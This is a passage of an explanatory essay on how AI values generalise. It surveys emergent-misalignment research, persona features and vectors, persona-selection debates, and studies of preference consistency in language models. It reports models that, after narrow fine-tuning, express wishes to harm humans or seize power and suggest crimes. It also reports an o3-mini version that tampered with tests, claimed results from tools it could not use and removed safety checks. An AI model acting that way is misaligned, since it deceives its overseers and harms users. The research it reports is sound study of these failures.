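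An agent can sometimes save effort by simplifying its values without changing its behaviour, for example by deleting a value that always loses to the others. Ruthenis's account would also give a different result in the library example. An AI that had only translated its two values into "spread knowledge" would still care about the old books. After scanning them, it would notice that spreading knowledge no longer served both values, and it would keep the books. The two systems would behave alike in ordinary cases, but we could tell the accounts apart by finding cases where a broad aim conflicts with the narrower ones behind it.

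### Agents made of factions

AIXI gives the most weight to short programs, and nothing requires it to keep its existing goals. Ngo asked how our idea of an ideal agent would change if preserving goals mattered as much as simplicity. His later work on *coalitional agency* treats an agent as a group of subagents that cooperate and compete, each of which may contain smaller subagents. The cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky proposed a similar picture of the mind in the 1980s. For Ngo, a subagent is a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, as small as some desires about one object or as large as an ideology.

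He begins with the difficulty of merging two agents into one. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if several expected-utility maximisers combine into a larger one, then under plausible assumptions the larger one must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each gets one unit of utility from every cake they receive. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, giving Alice all the cakes scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, while sharing them equally scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, so Alice gets them all. Bob would get them all if the weights were reversed. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so even a tiny bribe could determine which one is chosen.

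Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin. But a merged agent that prefers the coin toss to either certain outcome violates the axiom of independence, so it isn't maximising expected utility. The loser would also be tempted to break the agreement. The example is somewhat artificial, because it assumes that the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If each cake were worth less than the one before, a weighted average could favour sharing. But Ngo is still right that a fixed average can't protect Alice and Bob separately after they merge, which makes merging risky for both.

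Ngo thinks subagents would do better to agree on a procedure, preferably one in which none of them could gain by cheating, such as sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Subagents could also divide up responsibilities, take turns at random or vote. For an agent with many subagents, he suggests using prediction markets to combine their beliefs, auctions to decide which plan to carry out, and votes to weigh their values. In one kind of vote, an option with 30 percent of the support has a 30 percent chance of winning, so minorities have something to bargain with.

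The library's two values could form such a coalition. One might control the storage budget and the other the lending policy, and they could bargain over fragile books. This arrangement would preserve both values and could work smoothly for years, so the AI would have high internal efficiency and high goal persistence. But it would miss some opportunities, because a single manager who gave proper weight to both values could coordinate storage and lending better. There would be no guarantee, however, that the manager would keep caring about either value.

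A critic objected that such coalitions are unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader would be a much worse deal than a compromise. He conceded that coalitions sometimes collapse, as countries sometimes become dictatorships, but he thinks countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. The critic also thought the theory had too little mathematics to predict much, and Ngo himself calls it a rough sketch. He conjectures that bargaining among expected-utility maximisers would often lead to a system of markets, auctions and votes like his, but he has not proved it.

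In *On Goal-Models*, an essay from early 2026, Ngo questions whether agents need utility functions to describe what they want. A *goal-model* is like a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function scores every possible world, usually on a few simple features. An architect with a goal-model of a great cathedral knows in detail how the parts should fit together, but may not know how to compare a 40 percent chance of one flawed cathedral with a 70 percent chance of another. The architect repeatedly notices what is wrong and moves closer to the ideal, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

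A goal of this kind may take many bits to describe and still guide steady work for decades. It might also better survive a change in the agent's ontology. One commenter suggested that a goal-model includes some account of how its parts relate and why they matter, which would help an agent repair its goals when something they depended on turned out not to exist. For example, an architect who knows what a vault is for can redesign it after learning that the planned stone is too weak. Ngo says the idea is still unformed, and that he doesn't know exactly what a world model is either.

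This method works best when the goal is already close. A student who hopes to run a large company can't steer towards that position directly and first has to choose among careers. Ngo thinks people make such choices by preferring plans that fit an identity they want to protect, such as being a good person or being successful. In his view, identities ultimately come from what a person's brain has rewarded in the past, but once established, they can withstand a great deal of punishment, and for some people even torture. A woman who thinks of herself as honest may therefore tell the truth at work, at home and in court, even though she has never ranked the possible outcomes and couldn't reduce her other values to honesty.

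## Narrow training that changes values across tasks

If a woman is honest everywhere because of how she sees herself, changing how she sees herself should change her behaviour everywhere. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by training it to behave badly in one narrow task and then checking how it behaves in unrelated ones. If a separate stored habit governed each task, the training should leave the model's behaviour in the other tasks mostly unchanged.

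### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known test of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. The researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Some answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take power over them. *Emergent misalignment* is now the usual name for broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training.

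Researchers measure it by having a second model score each answer for alignment and for coherence, which here means making sense. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for coherence but below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the original experiments found misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code.

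Two controls help to explain the result. Models trained on safe code for the same requests stay close to zero. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the other control, in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The model learns from essentially the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned. So the flawed code alone isn't enough to cause the effect, and it matters whether the user wanted the flaws. The effect also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into obeying harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that affected models may still refuse such requests.

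Most of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. If every question got a misaligned answer 20 percent of the time, two runs of the same question would match, with both misaligned or both not, only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Before the training, they would nearly always have matched. So the training spread a bad tendency across many topics but made the model less consistent from run to run. The rate of misaligned answers also varies by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 for individual questions.

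In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested whether the effect was limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. When a user said they needed money quickly and asked for ideas, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

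They also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model produced its own answers, rather than being shown wrong ones written by someone else, and received higher scores for inaccurate ones. A score carries much less information than a full written answer, but many of the resulting models still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In terms of description length, a concept the model already has may take very few bits to select.

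### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice usually learns to give bad answers on other subjects too, although it could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions.

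The first attempt to keep the change narrow was to add good advice on other subjects to the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when one in six examples was bad. When one in thirteen was bad, the model was no longer broadly misaligned, but it also gave almost no bad medical advice. These mixtures are informative because the model could fit the data better by treating medicine differently from other subjects.

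The method that worked penalised changes outside medicine directly:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × divergence on other subjects.

The divergence measures how far the new model's word probabilities differ from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so the network could represent the narrow behaviour. Some models trained with a weaker penalty looked perfectly narrow but showed general misalignment when the researchers scaled up the learned change.

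Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms. The simplest was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The other two used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries. A rank-1 addition has only 10,000 adjustable numbers, and a rank-32 addition has 320,000.

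To measure *efficiency*, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to do it. To measure *stability*, they mixed each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y.

When ε is 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. The narrow solution got worse faster in every form the researchers tested. When they removed the penalty and kept training a narrow model, it became generally misaligned.

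It is easy to see why the general solution might be simpler. The model starts out giving good answers, so training has to specify only a change, and roughly

L(narrow change) = L("answer badly") + L("if the question is medical").

One commenter found it more surprising that the general solution fits the medical examples better. A team member suggested in reply that the narrow model sometimes fails to apply its condition, and that even rare failures can raise the loss a lot. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per answer. The narrow model gives 95 in 100 answers a probability of 0.6, but gives the other five only 1/1024 because it fails to recognise that the question is medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.2 bits.

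The commenter doubted this because language models are very good at recognising medical questions and, when unsure, could assume that a question is medical. A simpler policy may instead have an advantage because training reaches a good version of it sooner than a good version of a complicated one. The team had not yet tested its explanation.

Another commenter noted that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model trained on that output might learn the instruction alone more easily than the instruction plus a condition on when it applies. This wouldn't explain the o3-mini results, where the model wrote its own answers, or the broad misalignment caused by a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from the most down-voted human answers to chemistry questions.

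Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

The spread of changed values from narrow training to other tasks is probably the best experimental support for the compression argument as applied to values. A single change to a network can affect its advice about medicine, money and politics, and training produces such a change more readily than one that applies only under certain conditions. But the short description covers only the change to an existing model, and the rest of the model may be as complicated as before. "Answer badly" also isn't a final goal. One answer proposes robbing a bank and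 another gives dangerous diving advice, and there may be no outcome that both would serve.

### Looking for the source inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from text of the kind GPT-4o had seen in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad answers. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

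The most powerful of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. In the main comparison, its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several other features on the list related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some o3-mini models.

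A feature that both predicts and controls behaviour in many tasks is much better evidence of a shared source than behaviour alone. But the source consisted of several features, and different datasets activated different combinations of them and led to different misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern that any one feature produced.

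*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, starts from a named trait such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects the model's activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts the averages:

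v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor v for drift in a model. Marks and colleagues report that the same vectors respond to instructions, examples in a prompt and fine-tuning, which suggests that all three work through shared mechanisms. The "evil" vector also breaks down into smaller features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

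Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a misalignment direction causes misaligned answers by moving it from one Qwen2.5 model to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions of the same size. In another model, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent, so other parts of the network must have contributed to the rest.

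### Forgetting, capacity and narrow results

A rival explanation is that narrow training undoes a model's earlier safety training. The model would then behave more like the pre-trained model, whose training data included plenty of unpleasant text. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of misaligned models correlated with those of the pre-trained model at about 0.3 on average, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation between questions.

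In their chemistry data, even the highest-rated human answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-4o on human-written data, some of it harmless. Within five to ten steps, the model began to give misaligned answers, but it also became incoherent. Among versions of the model that were still coherent, misalignment was below 1 percent. Wang and colleagues think this is probably different from the effect of bad advice.

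Forgetting can't explain everything, because training on correct answers generated in the same way as the wrong ones did not cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that training on bad advice broadly misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before that, it scored 7 percent on their measure, mostly because of a few specific faults. It had no safety training to forget, although it might have forgotten some of its training to be helpful. Drake and Eberstadt measured general drift towards the pre-trained model separately from movement along the misalignment direction. The drift was large, but only that movement was specific to emergent misalignment.

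They also found that training on insecure code had almost no broad effect when they updated every weight of Qwen2.5-32B. Only 0.3 percent of all the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations moved slightly away from the misalignment direction. When they instead trained the model with low-rank additions on the same data, 3.4 percent of the answers were misaligned.

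Their explanation is that a small addition to the weights has little capacity to learn the details of insecure code, so adopting a generally bad character is a useful shortcut. When every weight can be trained, the network can learn the code itself without the shortcut. This fits the idea that a generator is useful when storage is scarce. It also suggests that a system with more capacity may keep a bad habit separate from everything else, much as Ngo expects large networks to be under less pressure to simplify their values.

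But the same researchers found that training on bad medical advice did cause broader misalignment when they updated every weight, at rates above 20 percent. They suggest that such advice is closer to the bad character in the network's representations, so the network uses the character even when it has the capacity to learn the advice without it. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on insecure code in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which the researchers describe as full fine-tuning. Their study covers one model family, and some of its results come from a single training run. The evidence therefore doesn't show that updating every weight is generally safe.

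For models trained on bad medical advice, the effect of an intervention also depended on its timing. Removing a bad direction from a finished model can help, but when Drake and Eberstadt steered activations away from it during training, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 percent. Perhaps training changed the weights to counteract the steering, and those changes remained once the steering stopped. Chen and colleagues' preventive method fits this guess, because it steers *towards* the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest instead that the network spreads its solution to this task over many parts, so blocking one direction doesn't stop it.

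Sometimes a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task becomes more deceptive in other ways without becoming broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of its programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It scored 0 percent on their main measure of misalignment, but it was more likely than a version that didn't cheat to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that slowed its work.

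Misalignment also depends on the share of bad examples in the training data. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when three quarters of the code examples were insecure, but only a quarter of the health advice examples had to be bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, a level at which the tests detected no misalignment.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. Its misalignment almost disappeared within 35 steps of four examples each. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5 percent. A narrow correction can spread across tasks for the same reason a narrow fault can. The new values in these models had high reach across tasks but low persistence through training,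 so one kind of coherence was present without the other. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates may differ in the much stronger models of 2026.

### A generator of many characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a general explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread to other tasks. According to their *persona selection model*, a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting human writing requires some model of the people who wrote it or appear in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, since others had proposed versions of it from 2022 onward.

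On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the model initially assigns 90 percent probability to a helpful expert, 8 percent to a careless programmer and 2 percent to a malicious one. The expert would write a certain flawed program 1 percent of the time, the careless programmer 30 percent and the malicious one 80 percent. After the model sees one such program, multiplying and rescaling gives new probabilities of about 18, 49 and 33 percent. After ten, the malicious programmer is about 4,500 times as likely as the careless one. If the user had asked for the flaws, a helpful expert would have written them too, so the examples would not be evidence of malice.

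In the strictest version of the account, fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way, so 6,000 examples would make malice practically certain. But GPT-4o still gave mostly acceptable answers. That might be because a malicious character can often behave normally, but Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

A fourth possible character is helpful in everything except code. It fits the code examples as well as the malicious character does, so more of these examples wouldn't help decide between the two, and the difference in their initial probabilities would remain. Solomonoff's predictor would give a higher initial probability to whichever had the shorter description, but a language model's initial probabilities also depend on its training text. If most saboteurs in that text were otherwise kind and honest, training on the same insecure code might have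 changed the model's behaviour less on other tasks.

Some evidence supports this emphasis on the text. A model trained to use archaic bird names may go on to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. The naming task doesn't imply this, but the people who used those names lived then. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text led to better-behaved assistants, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones had the opposite effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* presents studying personas as an especially tractable way to influence how AI systems behave out of distribution.

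Marks and colleagues argue that reusing a character is a simple way to fit the later training. The network already has machinery for simulating agents with all sorts of goals, and nearly all the later training consists of conversations a helpful person could plausibly have. Training would then tend to adapt that machinery before building a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers.

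This provides a compact source of behaviour across tasks, as the compression argument requires, but that source isn't necessarily a single goal. One character's values may conflict with each other, as the surgeon's do, and different prompts may bring out different characters, as with the doctor and the pirate.

It is also unclear how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the underlying network runs characters the way an operating system runs programs, and has no aims of its own. On another, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant only as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If training rewarded a system for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared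 about it.

When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as a fragment of a computer file, as a pre-trained model might. This is some evidence against a strong hidden agent that pursues its goals in every setting. In another test, however, the Assistant's preferences affected text that was meant to be the user's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who offers a harmless task if a coin lands heads and asks for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. It gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across 50 variations, the trained model usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pre-trained version stayed near even odds.

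### Whether characters would survive much more training

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post from March 2026, treats the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but predicts that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Pre-training text contains no output from a superintelligence, so there is no such character to select. Developers would have to reach that level through heavy reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The system would then have to work out what a kind assistant would value in situations no human has described, and its answer might differ from the one humans would reach by reflection.

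The author gives a mechanism in the comments. Suppose a model's reasoning varies from run to run between the level of a clever person and a level no human has reached. The machinery that learned to imitate people will be most active in the weaker runs, so rewarding the best runs will strengthen new machinery and weaken the imitative machinery. The author also doubts that a preference for short descriptions would recover human values, since they consider their own values extremely complex.

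One commenter agreed that such training would build new machinery but expected the character to persist. Skill at proving theorems doesn't include a goal, and the training still rewards the model for using its skills on whatever task the user sets. The commenter worried more about relentless focus on a task, which the training would strengthen directly. In the stories a model has read, the most relentless machines are often the ones that destroy everything to make paperclips, so rewarding focus might also strengthen that character's other traits. Developers could counter this by alternating such training with training in good character, or by adding stories about determined machines that do good.

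Another commenter pointed out that fiction already has benevolent superintelligences, such as those that run society in Iain Banks's Culture novels. The author replied that a human wrote their lines. A model that learns from the novels can imitate a writer's idea of a superintelligence, but imitation doesn't give it the abilities of one. The machinery that later training builds to supply those abilities may have little connection with the character in the books.

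Marks and colleagues take the concern seriously because training can create goal-directed behaviour without drawing on a human character. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch by reinforcement learning become superhuman this way. Companies greatly increased reinforcement learning for language models during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that this made the persona account worse at predicting behaviour. They think the account could fail for systems doing work that no human character would fit, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

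## How consistent language models' preferences are

Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions about a coin suggest that a trained model can have preferences. Researchers can test whether a model's preferences are consistent by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looking for cycles and other contradictions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that more capable models have more consistent preferences. When other researchers later changed the questions or the permitted answers, some of the consistency disappeared.

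### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they gave the model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and treated the share of answers for an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

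They then fitted a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies somewhat from one choice to the next. In their version, the utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a coffee mug has 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/1, and the model should choose the kayak 84 percent of the time. If the two means were equal, it should choose each half the time.

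The researchers tested the fitted utilities by using them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Across all the models, prediction accuracy correlated with scores on the MMLU exam at 0.76.

Cycles also became rarer. If each preference were decided by a fair coin flip, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle on average. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent.

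Another test used gambles, which an expected-utility maximiser values at the average utility of their prizes. The researchers estimated each model's utility for a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, and compared it with that average. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was −0.68 when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for instance when the outcome was a party winning an election and the prizes were its possible candidates.

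Larger models also tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to something good. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion, so the preferences seem to draw on the models' knowledge of the world. In large models, the researchers could also estimate the utilities from the network's activations with a linear formula. This shows that the network contains the information, but doesn't prove that it uses it to choose.

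The study provides less evidence about goal persistence than about preference consistency. Larger models more strongly disliked described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, but a model can dislike a change without resisting it. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions raised its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, so that small model's preferences were easy to change.

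### A thousand numbers for 124,750 choices

The 500 outcomes form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. The fitted model summarises the choices in 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Like other generators, it also covers cases the researchers haven't asked about. By default, they ask about only 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, which is about 9,000 here, or 7 percent of the total.

Listing the preferred outcome for every pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits. A ranking of the outcomes takes only log₂ 500!, or about 3,770 bits. But if the ranking is wrong for 8 percent of pairs, identifying the exceptions takes about 50,000 more bits. The total is then about 54,000 bits, less than half the length of the list, and nearly all of it describes exceptions. If the ranking were wrong for 1 percent of pairs, the total would be about 14,000 bits.

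A consistent ranking compresses a model's choices, but consistency is a much weaker property than having one simple goal. Describing an arbitrary ranking takes 3,770 bits. A model could rank the kayak 212th and the mug 340th for no particular reason and still pass every test for cycles. If it cared only about saving human lives, we could derive its whole ranking from that goal and its estimates of how many lives each outcome would save, so the goal would add very little to the description.

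Mazeika and colleagues also found that when outcomes differed only in the quantity N of a good, a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b often fitted the utilities well. But each kind of good needed its own values of a and b, and the curves don't explain why a model values one kind more than another.

### What forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on the format of the questions. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and three times each. Its answers again produced a ranking of countries when a four-point scale required some preference. But when they added "no preference" as a fifth option in the middle of the scale, GPT-4o chose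 it in every comparison.

The original paper partly anticipates this objection. It notes that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright, and treats the forced choices as evidence of values that the denial conceals. GPT-4o may have learned in training to say that all lives are equal, and a hidden bias could matter if a model had to choose which of two patients gets the only ventilator. But when the model is free not to choose, the forced ranking doesn't predict what it will do. Khan and colleagues think models largely construct such rankings in response to the forced-choice format.

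Forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, since the model must pick an option in both cases. This matters when the answer depends on the order of the options. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first, but in both orders it preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A". They averaged the two orders, which records such answers as a 50–50 choice, and found that this improved predictions for a wide range of models.

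The example is good evidence that order matters mainly in close cases. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) similarly found that, in questions with many options, reordering mostly affects which of the few options a model already ranks highest it chooses. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the bias, and GPT-4o might pick whichever option is listed first over a range of sums, instead of being indifferent at exactly one. If it also answers "A" in both orders at $2,900, a trader could list the car first and get GPT-4o to give up $3,000 for it, then list $2,900 first and get it to give up the car for that amount. GPT-4o would lose $100, although its averaged answers would contain no cycle of strict preferences. The example has only three sums of money, so we can't tell from it whether this trade would work.

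Some models have a much stronger order bias. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option when asked to pick among priced alternatives, while GPT-4o showed little or no order bias. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders would give 50–50 for every pair, so there would be no preferences to explain.

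Mazeika and colleagues also varied the wording, punctuation and labels of their questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and inserted the questions into long records of software work. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. Khan and colleagues got less stable results from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the response scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

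These results may be compatible. When outcomes range from a mug to an asteroid strike, many of the choices between them are easy, and these keep the correlation high even if the model's choice between the mug and the kayak changes. Surveys on contested subjects include more close choices. A high correlation across all outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee a stable answer to any particular hard question.

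### One noisy ranking or several

In random-utility models, inconsistent answers are noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. They asked about every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They worded each question four ways and presented each pair in both orders.

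Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If it has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. In nearly every test, the models violated this condition more than such noise could explain. The violations remained significant (p < 0.01) when the researchers examined one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

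Most of these violations don't refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, because the formula allows each outcome to have a different variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives a 60 percent probability of preferring A to B, 84 percent for B to C, and only 69 percent for A to C. This breaks the condition, even though the means rank the outcomes A, B, C. But no choice of variances can produce a cycle, so the example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman counts against both versions.

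Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of consistent rankings, which is also how the board of three directors produced a cycle. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Describing Gemma 4 31B's answers took one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the dilemmas took nearly five. Answers from a large number of people took about 2.6.

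The researchers suggest that these rankings reflect the judgements of the many writers and annotators who contributed to the training data. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings for the populations of cities, which have only one correct order, so some of the rankings probably come from unreliable knowledge or habits of answering. A mixture can still be compact, since two rankings of 50 items summarise 1,225 choice probabilities with little more than 100 numbers.

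### Making an outcome better by degrees

A ranking of fixed outcomes may also fail to extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote better and worse versions of each. A series of seven versions might run from a slight delay in a species' decline to its full recovery. They kept 100 series that passed their checks and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model should prefer a full recovery to another outcome at least as often as it prefers a partial recovery to that same outcome.

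When 15 model configurations directly compared two versions of an outcome from the same series, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. But when 16 configurations compared the versions with other outcomes, an average of only 59.5 percent of the series kept the right order throughout. In the rest, at least one improvement made the model less likely to choose the outcome.

This standard is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. A series has six steps, so if failures were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean failing about one step in twelve. The models generally responded to the improvements, and knowing which version was on offer helped predict choices the researchers had held back. A model can also do well on this test by ignoring the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 percent, but its choices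 changed little from one version to the next. Only 58 percent of its series showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

Three sizes of GPT-5.4 allow a comparison within one family. The table gives the percentage of series that kept the right order.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
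| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning improved consistency at every model size, but the largest model was not the most consistent. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones may itself make preferences more consistent.

A broader comparison, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), supports the original claim about capability. It tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in the more capable ones. Both results could be right, because a more capable model may distinguish more firmly between very different outcomes, which makes cycles rarer, and still misjudge small improvements. On the current evidence, capability reduces cycles across a wide range of models but doesn't reliably make every part of a model's preferences more consistent.

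Consistency also varied by subject. Among the configurations with reasoning, an average of 89 percent of series about life and species kept the right order, compared with 39 percent for personal freedom and 43 percent for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. If so, better compression of that text could preserve the inconsistency, because the disagreements are part of what the model has to predict.

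### Other roles, other languages and conflicts between values

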